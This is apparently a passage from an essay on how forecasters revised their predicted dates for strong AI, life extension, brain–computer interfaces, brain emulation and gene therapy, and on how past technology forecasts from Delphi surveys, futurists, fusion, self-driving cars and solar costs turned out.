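Dwarkesh Patel's revisions bear most directly on the idea that people learn how hard a technology is by working with it. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models for his own work had lengthened his timelines. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, and they did not learn his preferences over time as an employee would. He named 2028 as an even bet for AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and 2032 for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

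Kokotajlo replied that they hardly disagreed about the taxes. They agreed that the obstacle was real but disagreed about how long it would last. Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he thought that once AI could automate coding, it would speed up the research needed to solve the remaining problems.

*Updating my AI timelines*, by contrast, reports a move to earlier dates after its author tried language models himself. He felt that others had come to see him as someone with late dates, and he had believed that models would struggle to reason through many steps without a mistake. Using ChatGPT and other models convinced him that this barrier was weak. He attributed the change to his earlier ignorance, because he did not think that ChatGPT's underlying model had major new abilities. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, seen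 most other forecasters move earlier, and cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from twenty years to between three and ten. Practical experience seems to move dates later when a tool is worse than the user expected and earlier when it is better.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He attributed the change to three months of debates, progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers, and METR's findings at Anthropic. His earlier essay gave 2032 for an easier milestone, so his forecast moved earlier by more than two years.

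Ege Erdil, co-author of the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, still expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that these probabilities were not hugely different. Full automation requires more than expert-level AI, so Erdil and Patel disagree less than their dates of 2040 and 2030 suggest.

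### Revisions compared

These are the best-documented revisions. The dates are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Earlier date (when given) | Later date (when given) | What was to arrive | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2050s (2020) | About 2040 (2022) | Transformative AI | Further thought, especially about which system would be enough |
| Kokotajlo | About 2050 (early 2020) | 2030 (Nov 2020) | Human-level AI, then the point of no return | Partly a changed milestone |
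| Kokotajlo | 2027 (Jan 2025) | Dec 2030 (Jan 2026) | AGI | Slower progress than expected, new arguments, passage of time |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (Jan 2026) | Mid 2028 (Apr 2026) | Automated coder | New AI systems and a lower requirement |
| Kokotajlo | Mid 2028 (Apr 2026) | Nov 2027 (Aug 2026) | Automated coder | New methods, and slowdowns excluded |
| Lifland | 2060 (2021) | 2050 (Jul 2022) | Transformative AI or AGI | Benchmark results |
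| Lifland | 2031 (Apr 2025) | 2035 (Nov 2025) | AGI | Corrected and replaced models |
| Lifland | Early 2032 (Jan 2026) | Mid 2030 (Apr 2026) | Automated coder | New AI systems |
| Patel | 2032 (Jun 2025) | By 2030, not a stated median (Nov 2026) | Learning on the job, then superintelligence | Progress in mathematics, METR's findings, debates |

Modelling and further thought moved some of these dates earlier and others later. News mostly moved dates earlier, but Kokotajlo moved his later in 2025 partly because of slower progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that one item of news can affect a forecast twice. If AI turns out to be more useful for research than expected, it is already closer to the goal and will also speed up further progress. The author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected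 it to be considerably faster.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows the same pattern in a larger group. It collects repeated forecasts from 13 people, FutureSearch itself and Metaculus of roughly when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The dates generally moved earlier before 2025, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. There were a few exceptions. AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's date did not move earlier before 2025, and Benjamin Todd's was the only one to move earlier during 2025. The dates that moved later that year included those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford.

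FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time and accepted fairly different definitions, so the comparison is better evidence of which way forecasts moved than of how far. It also does not separate out the effect of time passing, so the moves to earlier dates in 2023–24 and 2026 are more striking than the moves to later dates in 2025, some of which forecasters might have made without any bad news.

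### Why these forecasters are not a random sample

FutureSearch could include only people who had published at least two precise forecasts. Most famous people in AI give no precise date, and those who do seldom update it. As with published predictions in general, people with early dates probably dominate the record. Journalists are also more likely to notice a forecaster whose first date was startling. If they report mainly on revisions by people who started with very early dates, they will find many revisions to later dates, because a very early date has more room to move later than earlier.

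The forecasters also influence one another, so their revisions are not independent evidence of how studying AI changes a forecast. Kokotajlo moved his date in 2025 because of Lifland's argument, and Lifland had moved his in 2024 partly because of the people he spent time with. In August 2026 Kokotajlo adjusted an input toward the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who also appears in FutureSearch's comparison.

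The largest gap in the record is at the beginning. Kokotajlo started following AI around 2013, but his first recorded figure is from 2018. Lifland began thinking about AGI in 2018, and his first recorded date is from 2021. Their earliest recorded medians were late, about 2070 and 2060, and then moved much earlier. Beginners are said to do the reverse, but each forecaster had already known about the subject for several years when he gave his first recorded median. Nobody wrote down what they would have said in their first few months, when a beginner is supposed to learn how hard the work is.

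## Dates for human augmentation

Human augmentation has a thinner record of forecasts than AI. Most are statements by individuals, many of whom were building the technology or raising money for it, and very few surveys have repeated a question with the same people. One can still compare how far each person's predicted date moved with how far it would have moved through the passage of time alone. The reasons for a delay also matter, because problems in the laboratory suggest that the work was harder than forecasters thought, whereas a shortage of money does not.

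### RAND's 1964 survey

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described one of the few panels, a Delphi survey that they ran for RAND. Eighty-two people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered up to four questionnaires spaced about two months apart. Several of the questions concerned human augmentation:

| Development | Median date | What has happened since |
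|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | First clear success in 2000 |
| Drugs that raise intelligence | Between 2000 and 2020 | No drug does so lastingly |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Implants restore some lost abilities |
| Control of ageing that adds 50 years to life | Between 2020 and 2100 | Not achieved |
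| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | Experiments in mice |

The experts disagreed most about the link between brain and computer, for which the science panel's answers ran from 1990 to never. In the survey as a whole, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two thirds to five thirds of the median wait, which would mean 2001 to 2057 for a median wait of 56 years.

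Gordon and Helmer published the median dates from successive rounds for only a few items. The median for gene repair moved later, from 1993 to 2000, and then stayed there. The median for widespread use of drugs to change personality moved earlier, from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983.

Before the last round, the panel read why a minority expected a longer wait. The minority said that gene repair would require doctors to treat embryos, which they could not reach inside the womb. They also said that research on personality drugs had barely begun and that the public would resist the drugs. Even after reading these objections, the panel left its median date for gene repair unchanged and moved its median date for the drugs 17 years earlier.

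This is weak evidence about learning, because the questions and the people both changed. Gordon and Helmer reworded the item on heredity to cover only some defects and require only that the method be feasible. Nearly half of the science panel's members answered just one of the four questionnaires, and about 8% answered all four.

The later date for gene repair was very accurate. In April 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had given infants with a severe immune deficiency a working copy of the gene they lacked. The obstacle that had worried the minority was real, but the doctors avoided it by treating bone marrow cells after birth.

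The move to 1983 for personality drugs is harder to judge. Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists* predicted that people would widely accept such drugs well before 2000, and Helmer imagined someone buying a remedy for a grouchy spouse. Antidepressants did become common in the 1990s, but doctors prescribe them to treat illness. Bauman (2020) reviewed the survey for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and noted that nobody had yet learned to control ageing. The panel had put recording information in the brain more than six centuries away, but military researchers had already had some success with mice.

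### De Grey's and Kurzweil's dates for life extension

The British theorist Aubrey de Grey regards ageing as an accumulation of damage that doctors could repair every few decades. According to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), he coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004. It means the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year.

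De Grey's argument does not need a perfect treatment. His Edge essay, *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, considers therapies that make 60-year-olds biologically 20 years younger. The same therapies would work less well the second time, because they would repair only the easier kinds of damage. But the patients would have gained about 20 years, in which researchers could learn to repair more. He also listed tools that were still missing, such as a safe way to get genes into all of the body's cells.

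De Grey and Ray Kurzweil have both given dates several times. Kurzweil's dates are for escape velocity, while de Grey's are for either escape velocity or the first therapies strong enough to lead to it. De Grey argues that the two will arrive at about the same time.

| Forecaster | When he spoke | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey | 2005 | 25 years, given enough money | 2030 |
| De Grey | 2019 | 18 years | 2037 |
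| De Grey | 2024 | 12–15 years | 2036–2039 |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | 10 years | About 2010 |
| Kurzweil | 2018 | 10–12 years | 2028–2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | 5–11 years | 2029–2035 |

De Grey's predicted date for escape velocity moved seven years later between 2005 and 2019, half as much as it would have under a constant hazard. His predicted wait fell from 25 years to 18, as it would have for someone who in 2005 thought escape velocity equally likely in each of the next 50 years. So his forecasts up to 2019 look like those of someone who learned only that the therapies had not arrived.

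He gave other reasons, however. Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference* describes the 18 years as a cut from his previous figure of 20. He cited growing evidence that the ageing processes influence one another more than he had thought, so repairing one kind of damage might also reduce others. Further study had apparently made the problem look easier. But if he had given the 20-year figure two years before, his predicted date had not changed.

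In another interview, published in Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he put even odds on a wait of 20 to 25 years right after saying that "nobody has the faintest idea how long it's going to take". A forecaster this unsure of the chance of success in any given year should expect his date to slip by more than a year for each year without success.

De Grey's first forecast had two stages. In a 2005 TED talk, he expected researchers to rejuvenate mice within about ten years if they had the money, and gave even odds that humans would follow within another fifteen. He said the public underestimates how difficult science is and would probably expect the second stage to take only five years. The mouse stage is well behind schedule. His own foundation did not begin its first large study of combined treatments in mice until 2023. The March 2024 forecast of 12–15 years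 fits his original fifteen-year gap only if the mouse result was about to arrive.

Lack of money explains part of this delay. De Grey had asked for roughly $100 million a year, but for most of the 2010s the charity he co-founded spent a few million a year. A forecast that depends on funding has not failed if the funding never came, but it can't be scored either. The New Yorker reports that Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman have since put money into research on ageing, which makes this excuse weaker.

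Kurzweil's date slipped faster. Around 2000 he expected longevity escape velocity within about ten years, and in 2018 he still expected it in 10–12. His expected wait had barely changed, as it would under a constant hazard. According to doc.surf's *Longevity escape velocity*, he gave a range of 2029–2035 in 2024. The middle of his range had moved about three years later in six years, which shortened the wait from about 11 years to about 8.

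The forecasts are also for different events. The essay *How likely is it that longevity escape velocity (LEV) will be achieved* is about widely available treatments that make any adult who wants them biologically younger. The date de Grey gave in 2024 is for the first therapies that could add a few decades of healthy life. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024) warns that such therapies might not be easy to get, and that their effect on human lifespan would probably be unknown for at least ten to twenty years. Adding ten to twenty years to de Grey's dates would put proof of that effect between about 2046 and 2059.

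### Olshansky's case from death rates

S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy will slow. In a 2024 paper, he and three colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in ten populations, most of them among the longest-lived in the world. Gains slowed over that period, and in almost all the populations they fell below 0.3 years per calendar year, the rate that he and his colleagues call radical life extension.

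A rule of thumb shows how far this is from escape velocity. An adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, each person would have the risk of someone eight years younger and would live about eight years longer. To add a full year of life expectancy each year, death rates would have to keep falling by about 8.3% a year, since

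(1 − 0.083)^8 ≈ 1/2

An ageing person's risk of death would then stop rising. A 2% annual fall in death rates at each age, which is good by past standards, adds only about 0.23 years to life expectancy each year.

De Grey replies that past death rates reflect medicine that treated heart disease, cancer and other illnesses one at a time, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if doctors repaired the underlying damage. Olshansky accepts part of this, because his limits apply only while nobody can slow ageing itself, and he has campaigned for research on doing so. *Profs Peer Into Crystal Balls* (Tell, 2006) reports that one of his allies in that campaign, the gerontologist Richard Miller, told *New Scientist* in 2006 that a pill to slow ageing within 50 years was not far-fetched. Death rates therefore can't predict when a breakthrough will come, but they do show that it had not begun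 by 2019. Kurzweil's date thus requires life expectancy to start rising several times faster within about fifteen years of 2019.

Olshansky has also bet on his opinion. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Each man put $150 into an investment fund, which will go to the winner's heirs in 2150, and they doubled their stakes in 2016. Austad wins if by then someone has reached 150 with a sound mind. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record for the longest life.

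Neither man has changed sides in 25 years, but the bet is a poor test of de Grey's dates. The person whose long life wins the bet for Austad could be 80 years old in 2080, so Austad could be right even if no treatment for ageing appears until long after the 2030s.

Trials of existing drugs can also be delayed for commercial reasons. In 2015 a group led by Nir Barzilai discussed with American regulators a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in about 3,000 older people. The trial would test whether the drug delays several diseases of ageing at once. Ten years later it had not started, mainly because no company stood to profit from a drug without a patent. The delay was therefore not a response to discouraging results from the trial.

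### Brain–computer interfaces

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes an implant that reads signals from the brain through very thin threads. Musk repeatedly said when the company would first put one in a person:

| When he spoke | First human implant |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | By the end of 2020 |
| February 2021 | Possibly by the end of 2021 |
| December 2021 | 2022 |
| November 2022 | In about six months |
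| Actual date | January 2024 |

The first of these forecasts allowed at most 17 months for work that took 54. Each revision was also too early, although the error shrank as the actual date approached. This is a typical case of the planning fallacy, since Musk was predicting his own company's work.

The delay came mostly from Neuralink having to build a wireless implant that was safe enough to leave in the head. An earlier implant had already worked. Matthew Nagle, a paralysed man, received it from an American research group in 2004 and used it to move a cursor by thinking. According to Reuters, American regulators rejected Neuralink's request for a human trial in 2022 because they were worried about the battery, about threads moving through the brain, and about whether surgeons could remove the device without harm. They gave permission in May 2023.

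The regulators were asking about engineering, so the delay was not purely regulatory. In the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, most of the threads did pull back from the brain within weeks. The company recovered much of the lost performance by changing its software, and placed the threads deeper in the next patient. The problem would have existed under stricter or looser rules, though these would have changed who discovered it and when.

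Musk's more ambitious dates have been no more accurate. In 2017 he expected a product for people with severe brain injuries in about four years, and one that healthy people could use in eight to ten, or between 2025 and 2027. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants in its trials, all with serious disabilities, and no approved product. The RAND panels had asked about a link that extends a healthy person's intelligence, and no company is close to selling one. Surgery is part of the reason, because healthy people can already use a keyboard and so have less reason than paralysed people to risk a brain operation to control a computer.

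### Brain emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. They concluded that if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulating small mammals' brains one or two decades earlier. They also estimated when a $1 million computer would be fast enough. The earliest dates were 2019 for a simple model of firing neurons, 2033 for a detailed electrical model, and 2044 for a model that includes the cell's chemistry.

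The first of these dates was too early. It depended on computers reaching 10^18 operations per second, and the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Computing speed no longer holds the field back. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* divides the work into three parts: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling both on a computer. The report's overview, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier. Nobody has recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single neurons.

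According to the overview, faithful emulation is increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and small fish. It could happen within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many as a fruit fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

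If a few decades means 20 to 40 years, the date has moved from before 2050 to somewhere between 2045 and 2065. It may not have moved later at all, or it may have moved by about 17 years, the time between the two documents. Neither document gives a probability for its date, so a closer comparison is impossible. It is clearer what forecasters learned in that time. They had new ways to image brains and a map of an entire adult fly's wiring, and they had discovered that gathering the data was harder than buying the computers. On the project page for *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Sandberg calls the report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen.

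Sandberg and Bostrom were cautious compared with Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. In 2009 Markram said his team could build a model of the human brain within ten years. He later helped launch a European project that ended in 2023 without such a model, despite a planned budget of about a billion euros. Still, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, which partly explains its slow progress.

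### Gene therapy and genetic enhancement

American doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy for an inherited disease in September 1990. They treated a four-year-old girl with ADA deficiency, which disables the immune system. By 1995 more than a hundred trials were under way or approved, but a panel advising the US National Institutes of Health found that none had clearly shown a benefit. It blamed poor methods of getting genes into cells, criticised researchers for overselling their results, and recommended a return to basic research. Even so, W. French Anderson, who had led the 1990 trial, expected in 1999 that gene therapy would be among the treatments for virtually every disease within twenty years.

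Gene therapy had its first clear success in the next few years, but it also caused serious harm. A teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in an American trial in 1999. Several of the infants treated in Paris later developed leukaemia, because the virus that carried the new gene had inserted it beside a gene that can cause cancer. Regulators stopped many trials while researchers designed safer viruses. The European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. By 2019, Anderson's target year, American regulators had approved only a handful of gene therapies. Britain approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2023, for two blood disorders.

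The first gene therapy trial for ADA deficiency began in 1990, and doctors in Milan reported a convincing success twelve years later, in 2002. That delay was mostly scientific. The European Union approved their treatment in 2016, after another fourteen years that included long follow-up, the search for a company to manufacture the treatment, and the approval itself. Someone who studied the biology in 1990 might have foreseen the trouble with getting genes into cells, but would have learned little about the delay after 2002.

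None of these treatments enhances a healthy person. Gordon and Helmer warned in 1964 that "selective eugenic control" might be only a generation or two away. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years. Law and public opinion are therefore one barrier to genetic enhancement. Another large barrier is technical and became visible only through research. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so editing a few genes would hardly change it.

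Making eggs and sperm from stem cells might offer a way around it. Parents could then choose from hundreds of embryos, instead of the few that a fertility clinic can usually provide. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an international group of scientists and ethicists, thought human eggs or sperm made this way might be 5 to 15 years off, or between 2013 and 2023. Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from such eggs in 2012, but nobody had managed it in humans by 2023.

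Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led much of the work in mice, said in 2023 that the technology could be ready for humans in ten years. In 2025 he said about seven, which moved his date from 2033 to about 2032. Also in 2025, a team in Oregon that had made human eggs from skin cells by another method expected to need at least another decade before a clinical trial. Most of its embryos had stopped developing early, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes.

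The predicted date moved 14 years later over 17 years, measured from the middle of the Hinxton Group's range to Hayashi's latest date. The main reason is that human eggs take months to mature, compared with weeks for mouse eggs, and need support from ovarian tissue that researchers also have to grow. Regulation has hardly delayed anything yet, because there has been nothing to approve. It may do so later, since British law allows clinics to use only eggs and sperm from ovaries and testes, and a careful trial would have to follow the children for years.

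### Whether AI will shorten the wait

Forecasts of human augmentation increasingly depend on forecasts of AI. Kurzweil's 2024 date depends on AI simulating biological processes, which would let researchers test many treatments on a computer. In FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz describes a similar future, with AI and biotechnology together bringing escape velocity within reach of more people. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that this might include doubling the human lifespan.

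Amodei defended the idea that human lifespans could double by pointing out that life expectancy had already almost doubled in the twentieth century. Olshansky's work suggests that this is a weak precedent, because much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and young adults, who then had decades left to live. Few people in rich countries now die young, so another doubling would require old people to live much longer, which only slower ageing could achieve.

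The other common reply is that AI speeds up research more than it speeds up trials. The history of ADA deficiency gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If AI had made the twelve years of research ten times faster and left the rest alone, the total would have fallen from 26 years to

12/10 + 14 = 15.2 years

A tenfold gain in research would have made the whole process only 1.7 times faster. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, shows the same imbalance. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. More than four years later, it published results from a trial with 71 patients, and larger trials were still to come.

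Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the effect, and that better drugs would need smaller and shorter trials. This is plausible for a treatment that cures a visible disease within weeks, but less convincing for ageing, where the result that matters is how long people live. Regulators could accept a faster measure, such as a blood test of biological age, but someone would first have to show that changing the test result makes people live longer.

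Brain emulation might gain more, because much of its cost is routine human work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Software that made those corrections reliably would remove at least 95% of the total cost. The imaging would still occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so imaging one at the same rate would take more than 100,000 years of microscope time. Engineers would have to build much faster microscopes or many more of them.

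Forecasters who rely on AI have also tied their dates to AI timelines. Someone who expects AI to do most of the research on ageing should move her date for escape velocity whenever she moves her date for strong AI, even if nothing has changed in biology. This effect may not be large, however. AI improved greatly between 2018 and 2024, and Kurzweil kept his date for strong AI, but his range for escape velocity moved later.

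## How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Moving a date later improves a forecast only if the first date was too early. Nobody can check this for strong AI yet, and few of the dates forecast for human augmentation have passed. For other technologies, researchers have counted how many predictions on old lists came true.

If a panel gives well-judged median dates, about half of the technologies should arrive by those dates. A score of 50% is therefore good for median dates but poor for events that a forecaster called very likely.

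### Japan's Delphi surveys

Since 1971 the Japanese government has surveyed experts about every five years on when hundreds of technologies will arrive. Panels of specialists later judge whether each one is fully realised, partly realised or unrealised. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, shows how the 644 topics of the 1971 survey had fared by 1996:

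| Date forecast in 1971 | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 or earlier | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

All 560 topics in the first four rows had come due, most of them years before. About 26% had fully happened and 64% had at least partly happened. The dates were much too early if only full realisation counts. If partial realisation also counts, they were roughly right for topics due in the 1980s and still too early for those due in 1991–1995. Partial realisation is a very lenient standard, because a topic met it if one of its several parts had happened, or if its wording was loose enough to allow that reading.

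Later assessments found similar rates. In 2009, twelve panels judged the first five surveys, and *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics had at least partly come true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found about the same rate for 1,596 topics, mostly from surveys in the 1990s.

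The share of topics fully realised within twenty years fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The organisers had changed the questions, so the fall does not show that the experts were getting worse. Topics that experts expected soon made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. The first survey's 28% comes from a scoring in 1989, but NISTEP's judges found only 26% when they scored the same survey in 1996. A realised technology stays realised, so either the judges' standards or the set of topics they scored must have changed.

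Energy and transport had the lowest success rates. In the life sciences, many forecasts gave dates that were too late. Of 46 life-science topics that the fifth survey had placed after 2010, judges considered 29 at least partly realised by the end of 2009. One of these, a direct interface between the brain and a computer, was judged only partly realised, but the experts had expected it in 2020. The forecast for cloning was more clearly too late. Shortly before Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the Japanese experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo points out that a median does not show the minority who may see a breakthrough coming.

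NISTEP compared 382 topics that appeared with the same wording in the fifth and sixth of Japan's surveys, five years apart. The average forecast date was 6.3 years later in the sixth survey, early 2013 instead of late 2006. Dates for 342 topics moved later by at least three years, and dates for only two moved earlier by that much. In the chapter on materials, specialists concluded that, as research became more concrete, respondents had realised the work was much harder than they had thought.

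This is nearly the original claim about learning, but the figures give it little support. If a technology that has not yet arrived had the same chance of arriving each year, five years without arrival would have moved the predicted dates five years later, leaving only 1.3 years to explain. The second survey also included only unrealised topics, so the comparison left out any technology that had arrived early. Preventing the spread of cancer is typical of the topics whose predicted dates kept moving later. In every survey from the mid-1970s to 1997, experts expected a practical method in roughly 15 to 20 years.

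### Predictions for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% met this standard. The best predictions included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

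The failures were all things that had not happened by 2000, so those predictions were either too early or wrong. This method can't reveal predictions that were too late, because an innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success, and nobody counted the innovations missing from the list. The economist John Kay thought that anyone who had projected past progress in 1966 would have overestimated progress in almost every field and underestimated it only in electronics.

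About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. According to Albright, forecasters did better on computing because by 1967 it already had a steady trend of rising performance and falling costs that they could extend.

Military forecasts show a similar difference. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them in 2018. A technology counted as achieved if anyone had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit. The average score was 76%, with 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for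 weapons, protection and vehicles.

Nearly all the forecasts predicted that a technology would exist by 2020, so most misses were again too early, although some of the missing technologies could still have arrived in the last two years. The forecasts could not all have been right, because the sources contradicted one another. One predicted no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while others predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft.

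Kott and Perconti mention a far lower figure from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Fye's team allowed the event to be early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast wait. If a technology forecast for 20 years ahead arrived after 13, they would have counted a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have counted a success. The 76% therefore shows that most of the technologies the forecasters named did arrive, but it is little evidence of how well they judged the dates.

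### Kurzweil and other futurists

Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of 147 predictions he made were right. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were only a year or two off.

Others have scored Kurzweil much lower. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to judge the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated about two fifths of the 172 predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, and about a quarter of the 105 predictions for 2019. Most of the predictions described technology that people would be using by then, so the ones that failed were mainly too early. The blogger Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which an article had cited as proof of the 86% figure, and judged 7% of them accurate.

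The lists differ, but vague wording must also account for part of the gap between 7% and 86%. If a forecaster predicts that people will "routinely" use a device, a lenient judge can mark the forecast right because a few thousand people use it, while a strict judge can mark it wrong because most people don't own one.

To learn which forecasting methods work, Luu also scored other well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. For comparison, Luu chose people remembered for good forecasts, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who got 100%.

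The unsuccessful futurists tended to apply one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes. Kurzweil's was exponential growth. His forecast of longevity escape velocity by about 2010, for example, relied on his claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year. Luu found a rise of about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live. The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and learned from their errors.

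This suggests that knowledge improves forecasts, and that it would also have made Kurzweil's predicted dates later. But Luu scored the predictions alone and picked the successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison is only suggestive. Caplan's perfect record is also due largely to his choice of questions. He mostly bet against other people's unlikely predictions, which often succeeds but doesn't help predict when a new technology will arrive.

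### Fusion power and self-driving cars

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. RAND's 1964 panel expected it in the mid-1980s. More than seventy years after Bhabha's speech, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public.

Even forecasts of single experiments were too early. The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, had a 2012 target for getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, and first succeeded in December 2022. The international reactor ITER, under construction in France, was supposed to produce its first plasma in about 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034.

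A lack of funding explains some of the delay in fusion power, as it does for de Grey's forecasts of life extension. A 1976 American plan expected a demonstration fusion plant by about 1990 under its largest budget and no plant under its smallest, and the government spent less than the smallest.

Forecasts for self-driving cars have missed by less. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was about three years too early if a taxi service in part of one city counts as access, and much further off if access means a car that people can buy and use anywhere. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

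Brin and Musk were predicting their own companies' work, much as people in studies of the planning fallacy predict their own. They also had to get every part right, so the finish date depended on the slowest part. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver, and a reactor with one unsolved problem may produce no electricity.

### Solar and wind costs

Forecasts of energy costs have mostly erred the other way, by predicting too little progress. Rupert Way and three co-authors reported in 2022 that energy models had made 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. The average projection implies a 23% fall over ten years. At the actual rate, the cost fell that much in less than two years and by 80% over the ten.

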